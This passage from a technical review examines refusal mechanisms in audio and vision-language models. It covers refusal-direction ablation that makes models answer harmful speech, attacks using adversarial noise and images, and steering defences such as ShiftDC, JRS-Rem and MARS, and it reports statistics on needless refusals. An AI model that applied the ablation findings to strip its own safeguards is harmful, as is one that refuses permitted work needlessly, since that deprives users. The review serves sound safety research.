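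Needless refusals vary with the test set too. Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6 per cent of the harmless questions that Lin and colleagues had written to resemble harmful ones, but 1.31 per cent of those in Yang and colleagues' test. *AOR-Bench* (2026) finds that, in several audio models, system prompts stressing safety generally increase needless refusals. Adding a written description of the background reduced them in Qwen2-Audio, Step-Audio-Mini and Gemini-2.

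Behaviour is even weaker evidence of what happens inside the model for commercial voice products, because a refusal may come from another part of the system. OpenAI ran a separate moderation classifier on transcripts of what users said to GPT-4o and could block the output. OpenAI describes checks on speech during the conversation for its later GPT-Live-1 voice models, which can also delegate complex work to other models.

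### Where the refusal of speech depends on a direction

In September 2026, Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three text benchmarks, paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, and had a synthetic voice read them all. A request to write malware, for example, might be paired with a question about how incident responders contain it. Using the pairs in ten categories, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless speech at the last input position, at several layers of the model's backbone. They then tested the resulting directions on the 238 pairs in the other four categories.

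Their measure was the refusal margin $G(x)$, which is equivalent to the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, that of a refusal opening, $R$, to that of a compliant one, $C$:

$$G(x) = \log \frac{P(R \mid x)}{P(C \mid x)}.$$

A fall of 1 therefore divides the odds of a refusal opening, relative to a compliant one, by about 2.7. Foo and Lee removed the fitted direction at one site at a time in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 backbone layers. The table shows the results, with the exponential of the average fall in the last column.

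| Where they removed the direction | Change in margin | Relative odds of a refusal opening fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 | 1.01 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 | 1.15 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | 12 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | 1,200 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | 9,800 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | 230 |

Removing random directions moved the margin by at most 0.02 at any site. The model's lean towards refusing speech therefore depends on a direction in the middle and later layers of the backbone, and hardly on the directions tested at the projector. The audio route still matters, since replacing the encoder's entire output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips. Information about harm could also be spread across the projector's output in a form that a few averaged directions don't capture.

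The early layers may contribute more than the result for layer 8 suggests. When Foo and Lee removed the fitted directions from layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, nearly as much as at layer 16 alone. This may be because later layers compensate when only one early layer loses its direction. But the group includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself, so the test cannot confirm this.

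Foo and Lee gave the backbone the same requests as typed text and fitted a second direction at layer 16. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech lowered the margin 99% as much as removing the direction fitted on speech. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine of 0.76, so they are not identical, but the part that affects refusal of speech seems to be almost entirely shared.

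Shared wording could account for some of this transfer, since both directions came from the same sentences. Foo and Lee therefore tested 47 spoken paraphrases with little word overlap, using a direction fitted on other requests. Removing that direction still had 75% as much effect on the paraphrases as on the original wording. The model may also form something like an internal transcript and process that as text. The result would then be just as relevant to where spoken harm registers, but the conclusion would apply only to harm that the words convey. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector also appeared with three other synthetic voices, but Foo and Lee tested no recordings of people.

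### How much of the direction is about harm?

The harmful requests came from benchmarks and sounded like natural commands, while the harmless ones came from a fixed set of templates, so the direction could represent the form of a request as well as its harmfulness. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with natural harmless requests from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. The remaining effect is still far larger than the corresponding effect at layer 8 (−0.03), but the drop suggests that much of the original effect came from the choice of harmless requests.

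Their strictest control makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. They split harmless requests into two groups in eight different ways and fitted a direction between the groups each time. Removing these directions moved the margin by 0.47 on average. The largest shift was 1.89, slightly more than the shift from removing the refitted harm direction. The evidence is therefore stronger for the location of the effect and the transfer from text than for the claim that the direction represents harm.

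Changing the margin also does not always change the answer. The table shows four models in which Foo and Lee tested the direction on new categories. The fourth column is the starting margin plus the change, and the last is the share of original refusals that became harmful answers.

| Model | Margin before | Change | Sum | Refusals turned into harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75 |
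| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49 |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0 |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 would still lean towards refusal after the change, which may be why their answers mostly stayed safe. The starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, so adding them together gives only a rough estimate. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judgement of the full answer in 81 per cent of 180 cases, and in 97 per cent of those with a margin more than 3 from zero.

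The largest effects were in the backbone's middle or later layers in all five models tested, which supports a role for the backbone. The five models have backbones from three families. DeSTA2.5 is weaker evidence about speech than the others because it inserts a written transcript alongside the audio vectors, so its backbone can process the harmful words as text.

### Why did steering with speech fail?

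Lin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They turned harmful questions into speech and made a harmless version of each by changing a few words ("a fake bank statement" became "an official bank statement"). They then tried to use the resulting activations to make models refuse more, but this usually made the models less safe. They concluded that speech activations "cannot serve as a feasible operating space for safety steering".

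They tried two vectors, computed at each layer $l$ from average activations $\mu$ for 100 pairs:

$$v^l_{\text{safe}} = \mu^l_{\text{safe}} - \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v^l_{\text{refused}} = \mu^l_{\text{refused}} - \mu^l_{\text{complied}}.$$

The refused and complied groups contain only harmful speech. While the model wrote its answer, they added one-tenth of a vector to its activations. The next table shows the effect on harmful FigStep questions in three models. The published tables do not list refusals of harmful speech for these models, but the rates follow from two figures that they do contain, the refusal rate for safe speech, $RR_{\text{safe}}$, and the balanced refusal rate:

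$$BRR = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + RR_{\text{harmful}} - RR_{\text{safe}}).$$

| Model and measure | No steering (%) | $v_{\text{safe}}$ added (%) | $v_{\text{refused}}$ added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, refused | 43.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful answers | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, refused | 91.6 | 31.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, harmful answers | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral, refused | 43.2 | 30.8 | 36.0 |
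| Voxtral, harmful answers | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |

The results in the middle column are much less surprising than Lin and colleagues suggest. Their vector points from harmful speech to safe speech, so adding it shifts the model's representation of a harmful request towards safe speech. Foo and Lee's direction points the other way. Removing it lowered the refusal margin, and adding it to harmless speech raised the margin by 7.24. The two studies therefore agree on the sign of the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, the two models tested in both. If anything, the fall in Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals from 43.6 to 1.6 per cent suggests that a speech-derived vector strongly influences refusal.

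The last column is puzzling. The vector made refusals rarer in all three models in the table, although it points from compliance to refusal and should make them more common. Lin and colleagues report this test for five models, and harmful answers increased in all of them except Voxtral. In Qwen2-Audio, they rose from 51.6 to 90.8 per cent.

Several features of the experiment could be responsible. Sorting answers by refusal phrases would put some harmful answers in the refused group. Qwen3-Omni refuses most harmful speech, so its complied group was probably very small. Lin and colleagues also computed the vector at the end of the input but added it at every layer throughout the answer, whereas Foo and Lee changed one layer and measured the first word. A control with random vectors of the same size would show whether repeated additions in any direction disturb refusal, but *SARSteer* does not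 report one.

### Separation from the first layers

Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on t-SNE maps of Qwen2-Audio's activations. With typed questions, harmful and safe activations overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. With spoken questions, they were already separate in the early layers and stayed that way. Lin and colleagues argue that the two groups of spoken questions share no space through which a vector could move a request from one group to the other.

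But steering along a difference in means does not require the groups to overlap. Lin and colleagues themselves report that it works on typed questions at the depths where the groups have separated. Foo and Lee could distinguish harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly both at layer 8, where removing the direction had little effect, and at layer 16, where it had a large effect. Early separation is therefore compatible with the causal results. It may also reflect something other than harm, such as the length or sound of the recordings.

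A second piece of evidence comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations arrange matching items. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations for harmful questions and their safe twins, with the average row subtracted from each, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}.$$

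The score was 0.67 for typed questions and 0.06 for spoken ones. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that harmful and safe speech lie far apart, but the formula subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so it cannot measure the distance between them. Two groups with the same internal arrangement would score 1 however far apart they were. The low score means that spoken questions about similar topics relate to one another differently when the harmful wording changes. This is a notable difference between speech and text, but it does not explain why steering failed.

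To compare the studies directly, researchers could take harmful spoken requests that the model answers and add the vector from safe to harmful speech at one layer. Neither study reports this test. Foo and Lee added their direction only to harmless speech, and they measured the margin, not the full answers.

### A refusal vector from typed words

For their own defence, Lin and colleagues left the speech alone and changed the typed half of the input. They appended "I cannot assist with that." to the typed instruction and measured how the average activation moved:

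$$\hat{v}^l = \mu^l_{\text{harmful speech with refusal text}} - \mu^l_{\text{harmful speech}}.$$

Adding this vector directly also makes models refuse harmless speech. To reduce that effect, they ran principal component analysis on the activations for safe speech and kept the ten main directions, the columns of $U$. They removed the part of the vector that lies along those directions, then added what was left while the model wrote its answer:

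$$\hat{v}^l_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})\,\hat{v}^l, \qquad h'^l = h^l + 0.1\,\hat{v}^l_{\perp}.$$

Results on the spoken FigStep questions vary a good deal by model. A model that refused everything or nothing would score a balanced refusal rate of 50 per cent.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after (%) | Balanced refusal rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8 | 70.2 → 80.0 |
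| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0 | 61.4 → 88.8 |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8 → 0.0 | 57.2 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 → 31.2 | 71.8 → 80.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 → 5.2 | 95.3 → 94.0 |
| Voxtral | 34.0 → 30.0 | 71.4 → 69.2 |

Harmful answers fell in all six models, but only by a few points in Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. MiDashengLM stopped giving harmful answers, but became slightly worse at telling harmful from safe speech. The defence still compares well with a safety prompt called AdaShield, which cut Voxtral's harmful answers to 2.4 per cent but made it refuse 54 per cent of safe questions.

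The vector probably represents refusal more than harmfulness, because Lin and colleagues could also compute it from safe speech with the refusal sentence attached. That version lowered harmful answers to 27.6 per cent in Qwen2-Audio and 6.8 per cent in Kimi-Audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the same vector raised refusals of harmful speech from 43.6 to 61.2 per cent and refusals of safe speech from 0 to only 0.8 per cent. It could affect the two so differently only if the model already processed them differently, so the defence uses an existing distinction rather than teaching the model what spoken harm is.

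Together with Foo and Lee's transfer result, this suggests that the backbone's text refusal mechanism remains available for speech. D'Incà and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for images.

### Can refusal disappear while recognition stays?

Roh and colleagues trained audio models further on harmless speech, keeping the audio encoder frozen and updating only the backbone. In the worst case, training Kimi-Audio on harmless spoken questions that resembled harmful requests raised its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 4.62 to 87.12 per cent. In Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, activations for harmful speech also moved back along the refusal direction in layers 20 to 26. They conclude that the model "still detects harmful content but stops refusing".

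The fall in the refusal signal is plausible, but the evidence for continued detection is thin. Freezing the encoder guarantees that it outputs the same sound vectors, but the retrained backbone may no longer treat them as harmful. Testing a probe for harm in the backbone before and after training would address this more directly. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also fragile. Roh and colleagues computed it by comparing 519 refused requests with a single answered one, so it may mostly reflect the peculiarities of that request. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 requests, which provides a better basis for comparison.

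When a system prompt told the retrained models to refuse harmful requests, harmful answers on AdvBench fell close to zero. This would be evidence that the models still recognize harm if they also kept answering harmless requests under the same prompt. *AOR-Bench* shows that safety prompts often increase needless refusals in audio models, so the comparison also needs harmless spoken requests.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that speech and text are interchangeable. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on spoken questions raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.69 to 20.19 per cent, while training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered the rate to 2.12 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training raised the rate, to 9.42 per cent with speech and 16.35 per cent with transcripts. Evidently, a model can use shared layers to refuse speech and text and still respond differently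 to further training on each.

### Patching activations that noise has disturbed

Some attacks on audio models add carefully chosen noise that a listener barely notices. Djanibekov and colleagues found that such noise made Qwen2-Audio respond affirmatively to 79 per cent of harmful spoken questions and LLaMA-Omni to 92 per cent. Neither model did so with clean speech or random noise, so the failure comes from the carefully chosen noise rather than from speech itself.

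Their defence first finds the neurons that the noise disturbs most. They score each neuron by how far its activation $a_n$ differs between the noisy and clean versions of a recording, averaged over all $L$ positions:

$$s = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{n} \lvert a_n^{\text{noisy}} - a_n^{\text{clean}} \rvert.$$

They then replace the activations of the most affected neurons with their values from the clean version, a technique called activation patching. Patching worked better in the backbone than in the audio encoder. Patching only 5 per cent of the backbone's neurons prevented most harmful responses in Qwen2-Audio and left its score for useful conversation almost unchanged, going from 6.77 to 6.80 out of 10. Removing noise from the recording prevented 99.2 per cent of harmful responses but lowered that score to 6.28.

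The safety results are optimistic because Djanibekov and colleagues patched in activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. They used an automatically denoised copy only when they tested ordinary conversation and transcription. The method also triples the computation per answer. The automatic scoring counts meaningless replies as safe. On the question of where harm registers, the experiment mainly confirms that restoring clean activations can restore the model's behaviour on clean speech.

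### Training harmful and harmless speech apart

Yang and colleagues changed the model instead of correcting each input. They trained it on 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless twins, such as "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" and "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" First, they added a written instruction to refuse and recorded the last layer's activation for each harmful question, $\tilde{V}(d^h)$. Comparing these with the activations for the harmless twins, $V_0(d^b)$, gave an average change:

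$$\overline{\Delta V} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \tilde{V}(d_n^h) - V_0(d_n^b) \right).$$

This change also contains differences in meaning between the twins. Qwen models usually open a refusal with "I", so Yang and colleagues kept only the coordinates that most increase the score of that word and set the others to zero. Training then moves harmful questions by the resulting vector $\Delta V^s$ and harmless ones by its opposite. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $D_h$ and $D_b$ for the harmful and harmless questions, the loss is

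$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{d \in D_h} \lVert V_\theta(d) - V_0(d) - \Delta V^s \rVert^2 + \sum_{d \in D_b} \lVert V_\theta(d) - V_0(d) + \Delta V^s \rVert^2 + \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

The final term limits how far the weights move. The table shows harmful responses and needless refusals before and after training.

| Model | Speech with typed instruction (%) | Typed question (%) | Speech alone (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
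|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.65 → 7.54 | 19.49 → 0.46 | not supported | 1.14 → 2.51 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.11 → 5.94 | 10.93 → 2.80 | 6.17 → 2.40 | 1.31 → 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.00 → 2.06 | 13.09 → 2.69 | 8.63 → 1.66 | 1.66 → 2.17 |

Harmful responses to typed questions also fell, although all the harmful questions in training were spoken. Transfer usually runs from text to speech, so this result fits a refusal mechanism that the two share. It is weaker evidence about recognition, because the method trains the activation from which the model chooses its first word. Training could strengthen the link between harm the model already detects and the "I" that opens a refusal.

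The harmless twins seem important. In a simpler version that trained only the first word of the answer, replacing the twins with random harmless questions raised Qwen-Audio's needless refusals from 7.83 to 18.06 per cent. The amount of data may matter too. When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio by the full method with only 100 samples, its rate of harmful answers on the FigStep questions hardly changed, from 51.6 to 52.4 per cent, and its rate on another test increased.

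### Tone, other sounds and several inputs at once

All the main tests use synthetic speech in which the harm is in the words. OpenAI found no difference in GPT-4o's safety behaviour across a varied set of voices, including 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries, but said its tests might not cover intonation, background noise or overlapping speech. Lin and colleagues tested some vocal changes on Qwen2-Audio, with 50 clips of each kind. The model gave harmful answers to two clips with laughter, one unaltered clip, and none with a changed accent or louder emphasis. These requests came from AdvBench, which the model nearly always handles safely, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Foo and Lee also cite work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on how a speaker's emotion affects the safety of audio models.

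A harder case is speech whose harm lies in the tone. "You have a lovely house" can be a compliment or a threat, and a transcript would not distinguish the two. None of the experiments described here tests whether such a sentence moves activations along a harm or refusal direction. They also don't test this for harmful non-speech sound, such as a recording of an explosion with a typed question about how to cause one. Researchers have used non-speech sound as a distraction alongside harmful typed questions, but in those tests the harm is still in the text.

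*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tests models that accept text, images and sound together. In one example, MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused a typed request for content degrading people of one gender. When the request appeared as words in an image, with a typed instruction, the model began to list steps but shifted to warnings. When synthetic speech was added to the image and instruction, it gave detailed harmful steps. The paper also notes that a model may appear safe because it has not understood a complicated input.

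Yu and colleagues found neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni that were unusually active for harmful text, images and sound, which is some evidence that such models use some of the same components to process harm across input types. But their masking test used images with text, so it did not establish that the same neurons control refusal of speech. Foo and Lee's layer-16 direction would allow a closer comparison, because Qwen2.5-Omni also accepts images, but they removed it only while the model processed speech or typed text.

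## Can the shift be corrected while the model runs?

If an image shifts the activation of a harmful request away from refusal, several methods can shift it back before the model writes its answer, without retraining. They add a vector to the activation $h(T, I)$ of typed text $T$ with image $I$, or subtract one from it. They differ in which vector they use, its length, and whether they apply it to every input or only some. All of them need access to the activations, so they suit developers and people who run open models, but not customers who can only send inputs and read answers.

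### Subtracting the effect of an image

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM). The model processes the typed request once alone and once with a blank image $B$. The difference estimates what the mere presence of an image does, and CMRM removes it from the activation for the real image:

$$h' = h(T, I) - \alpha\,[\,h(T, B) - h(T)\,].$$

The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the effect to remove. The change applies to the last input position in every layer. The paper's final equation has the opposite sign, which would add the image effect a second time, but its derivation leads to the version above. A variant that needs less compute uses one vector per layer for a whole dataset, the first principal component of these differences.

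The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to the VLSafe requests, in which the harm is typed and the photograph is harmless.

| Model | Text alone | With image | CMRM, one vector per dataset | CMRM, one vector per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.91 | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.68 | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 |

The correction restored nearly all the lost safety. It was derived from blank images but also worked on real photographs, which supports the view that much of the effect on typed harm comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

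CMRM also removes any visual information that a blank image and a real one share, so it could make the model worse at using images. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0 to about 66 per cent. A later reproduction found much larger losses.

### Changing only the position along the harm direction

ShiftDC, which Zou and colleagues proposed in February 2025, tries to keep the visual information. The model first writes a caption $C$ of the image and processes the request with the caption in the image's place. ShiftDC then finds how far the image version lies from the caption version along the harm direction $r$, which comes from captioned requests, and removes only that part of the difference:

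$$h' = h(T, I) - \big(r \cdot [\,h(T, I) - h(T, C)\,]\big)\, r.$$

In the invented two-dimensional example, the harm direction was (1, 0), the typed request sat at (3.6, 1.5), and the picture moved it to (1.4, 5.5). If the caption version also sits at (3.6, 1.5), the difference is (−2.2, 4.0), and its part along the harm direction is (−2.2, 0). Subtracting that part gives

$$h' = (1.4,\ 5.5) - (-2.2,\ 0) = (3.6,\ 5.5).$$

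The request is back on the harmful side, and its second coordinate, which represents the visual information, has not changed. CMRM would change both coordinates. If a blank image moved this request by (−1.8, 2.5), subtracting that full shift would give (3.2, 3.0).

ShiftDC also handles harmless requests better than a fixed push would. Steering every request by 2.2 moved the harmless request at (0.5, 5.0) across the midpoint, to (2.7, 5.0). If that request's caption version has a first coordinate of 0.3, ShiftDC moves the request only to (0.3, 5.0), which is still on the harmless side.

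The formula always gives $r \cdot h' = r \cdot h(T, C)$, so ShiftDC replaces the image input's position along the harm direction with the caption's position. It therefore won't help if the caption misses the harm. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this account. The first two rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase, and the first row covers the eight categories of clear harm in MM-SafetyBench.

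| Test | No defence | Caption replaces image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn words, MM-SafetyBench | 53 | 13 | 10 |
| Drawn words, FigStep | 62.4 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| MM-Vet, score for understanding images | 30.5 | 25.4 | 30.4 |

Replacing the image with its caption made the model almost as safe as ShiftDC did. With ShiftDC, however, the model can still process the image itself, and the MM-Vet score reflects this benefit.

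Across all 13 categories of the benchmark, ShiftDC lowered the rate for drawn words less, from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent. The other five categories cover topics such as legal and financial advice, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered at least 82 per cent of the requests even when they were plain text. ShiftDC returns an input to its text position, so it cannot restore refusals that the model does not make for text.

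Zou and colleagues also asked four models whether each request was harmful. After the correction, the models judged image requests about as accurately as text requests, and false alarms rose by at most 1.6 points on three harmless collections. In Zhao and colleagues' text models, steering along the harm direction changed such judgements far more than steering along the refusal direction, so ShiftDC's direction seems to carry some information about harm itself. But the test can't show that the model recognises the harm in the picture, because the corrected position comes from a caption that may name that harm.

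*VLM-GUARD*, from the same month, uses several directions instead of one. It subtracts the activations of 64 harmless typed requests from those of 64 harmful ones and takes the main axes $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of the differences. The part of an activation that lies along these axes is

$$Ph = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (v_i \cdot h)\, v_i.$$

The method first removes $Ph$ from the last position. If $v_1 \cdot h$ is positive, which is taken as a sign of harmful intent, the method then adds $\alpha Ph$ at every position in selected layers. The first step resembles the ablation that Arditi and colleagues used to make refusals rare, so the added safety presumably comes from the second step. The second step must use the activation from before the removal, because otherwise there would be nothing left to amplify.

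In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction lowered the attack success rate from 34 to 6 per cent on 100 harmful requests paired with a blank image. On another 100 requests that need the image to make sense, the rate fell from 72 to 6 per cent, although a reminder to behave responsibly was enough to lower it to 10 per cent. The only measure of quality was perplexity, which shows how predictable the answers are to another language model. It rose from 12.2 to 13.1 on the blank-image requests. An answer that is wrong about the image or refuses a harmless request can still score well if it is fluent.

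### Undoing a push towards answering

ShiftDC takes its direction from harmful and harmless text. JRS-Rem, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the jailbreak direction $d$, which runs from harmful inputs that the model refused to harmful inputs that it answered. Fifty examples of each are enough to compute it. With $\Delta(x) = h(T, I) - h(T)$, the correction is

$$h' = h(T, I) - (d \cdot \Delta(x))\, d \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{d \cdot \Delta(x)}{\lVert \Delta(x) \rVert} > 0.2.$$

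The method corrects an input only when the image has clearly shifted the model towards answering. It doesn't need a caption, but it does need extra passes through the input before the answer begins.

Wei and colleagues compared this method with the earlier ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The HADES and MM-SafetyBench columns give attack success rates for harmful typed requests with a picture and drawn keywords. The other three columns measure ordinary ability. MME consists of yes-or-no questions about images and has a maximum score of 2,800.

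| Defence | HADES (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | MM-Vet | ScienceQA (%) | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |
| Caption replaces image | 31.6 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1,505.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1,573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1,754.9 |

JRS-Rem was the safest and barely reduced the model's ability. Removing the same amount of a random direction left the HADES rate at 84.2 per cent, so the choice of direction matters. The direction does not have to come from HADES, since one taken from MM-SafetyBench gave a HADES rate of 13.2 per cent.

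The two older methods did far worse here than in their own papers. CMRM lowered the ScienceQA score by about 2 points in Liu and colleagues' test and by 19 in this one. ShiftDC barely changed the MME score in Zou and colleagues' test but lowered it by 182 points here. Differences in the layers, correction strength or captions used could explain the gap, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. The table is therefore stronger evidence that JRS-Rem works than that CMRM and ShiftDC don't.

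The method has less to correct in newer models. On HADES, it lowered the attack success rate from 11.1 to 2.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4 to 0.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B also lost 1.5 points on ScienceQA and 15 on MME.

JRS-Rem also worked when the harmful content was only in the image, which is harder to explain. The attack success rate on such HADES requests fell from 67.0 to 35.3 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 67.7 to 3.6 per cent in InternVL-Chat-19B. The correction returns the activation to $d \cdot h(T)$, the position of the typed text without the image. In these requests the typed text is neutral, so the correction cannot have worked by restoring the model's refusal of a harmful text.

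Neutral text may happen to lie near the refused end of $d$, which would make the correction a general push towards refusal. Alternatively, the corrected model may have treated the line as if it had no picture and given a useless reply. Such a reply would count as safe, because Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three judges called the answer harmful.

An attacker might design images to avoid the correction. Wei and colleagues optimised an image patch against LLaVA-1.5-7B with full knowledge of the directions and the 0.2 limit. The patch succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for a patch designed without that knowledge. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of attack on one old model.

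Instead of changing activations, Dynamic Token Reweighting (2025) gives image tokens less weight, which limits how much an image can influence the answer.

### Steering only inputs that lean towards refusal

Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), which D'Incà and colleagues proposed in 2026, does not try to undo the image's effect on each request. Like SARSteer for speech, it strengthens a refusal signal that the model already has. It needs only typed requests and some images of random colours, in four steps:

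1. Re-centre the activation with the coloured images to get $\hat{h}$.
2. Project $\hat{h}$ onto the refusal direction $r$ learned from typed requests. If the result is zero or negative, leave the input alone.
3. Otherwise, measure the distance $\rho$ from $\hat{h}$ to the closer of two averages, one for refused typed requests and one for answered ones.
4. Move the original activation by that distance towards refusal.

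The last three steps amount to

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \rho\, r & \text{if } r \cdot \hat{h} > 0, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The distance $\rho$ limits the step, which should keep the activation in the region that text inputs occupy, but $\rho$ does not depend on how strongly an input leans towards refusal. An input that leans very slightly still gets a full step, and one whose visual content places it far from both averages gets a long one. The outcome therefore depends on the sign of $r \cdot \hat{h}$, which is why re-centring matters so much to this method.

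MARS steers a single layer, and only for the first word of the answer. D'Incà and colleagues choose the layer by scoring each one on typed requests, based on how well the refusal direction agrees across datasets and how clearly safe requests separate from unsafe ones. When they steered every layer of InternVL3.5 instead, its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, fell from 36.5 to 18.0 per cent.

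The next table gives results for HADES images with neutral typed text. "Judged safe" is the share of answers that Llama Guard, a classifier, classified as safe. The last column gives accuracy on MMMU, the benchmark that MMMU-Pro is based on.

| Model | Refused, before → after (%) | Judged safe, before → after (%) | MMMU, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9 → 59.2 | 37.4 → 82.1 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
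| Molmo2 8B | 17.2 → 95.8 | 41.0 → 97.6 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 16.7 → 88.3 | 62.6 → 79.8 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.0 → 98.3 | 92.0 → 99.6 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.3 → 99.5 | 91.2 → 99.8 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Refusals rose sharply in all five models, and four of them kept their accuracy. Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score, a drop that D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6 per cent of safe images in the captioning test, so a low refusal rate on easy, harmless inputs does not guarantee that a correction preserves accuracy on other tasks.

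Judged safety often rose less than refusals did. In InternVL3.5, refusals rose by 72 points but safe answers by only 17, because many of the original answers were harmless without being refusals. For Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, more than 90 per cent of the original answers were already safe.

A direction learned from text also raised refusal rates on video. When harmful clips were paired with harmless-sounding questions, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8 to 88.2 per cent, but InternVL3.5's rose only from 4.7 to 11.9 per cent. MARS raised LLaVA-1.5 13B's refusal rate on HADES by 32 percentage points from almost zero, although the model had refused only 33 of the 100 typed requests available for computing its direction.

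### A comparison at equal strength

Each of these papers used its own models, layers and strengths, so a better result could come from a better direction or simply from a larger change. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues held the strength fixed. They tested five models at three layers each, which gives 15 combinations. In each one they subtracted a unit vector $u$, scaled to the size of the shift that a harmless image causes for the same request:

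$$h' = h - \lVert \Delta(x) \rVert\, u.$$

They tried four choices of $u$:

- **Image direction:** the average shift caused by harmless images.
- **Text direction:** the difference between typed requests that the model refused and those it answered.
- **Attack direction:** the average shift caused by jailbreak images minus the average shift caused by harmless ones.
- **Random direction:** the control.

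A fifth defence left the activations alone and told the model to ignore the image.

The paper calls the text direction "CMRM-like" and the attack direction "ShiftDC-like", but these labels can mislead. CMRM's own vector is the effect of a blank image, so it is closer to the image direction. ShiftDC's direction comes from harmful and harmless text, so it is closer to the text direction. ShiftDC also removes only the part of the shift that lies along its direction, whereas the audit subtracts a vector as long as the whole shift. The audit therefore compares directions and does not rank the published methods.

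The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to the refusal rate for requests with jailbreak images, averaged over the three layers of each model. The instruction column uses the more forceful of two wordings.

| Model | Image direction | Text direction | Attack direction | Instruction to ignore the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 6 | 30 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 | 14 | 28 | 9 |
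| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 19 | 44 | 27 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47 | 36 | 18 | 57 |

The attack direction was the most effective defence in three of the five models, and the instruction was the most effective in the other two. Both had drawbacks in Pixtral. The attack direction lowered refusals by 9 points at the earliest layer, and the instruction lowered accuracy on questions about Chinese culture by about 4 points. Random directions lowered refusals by 1 point on average.

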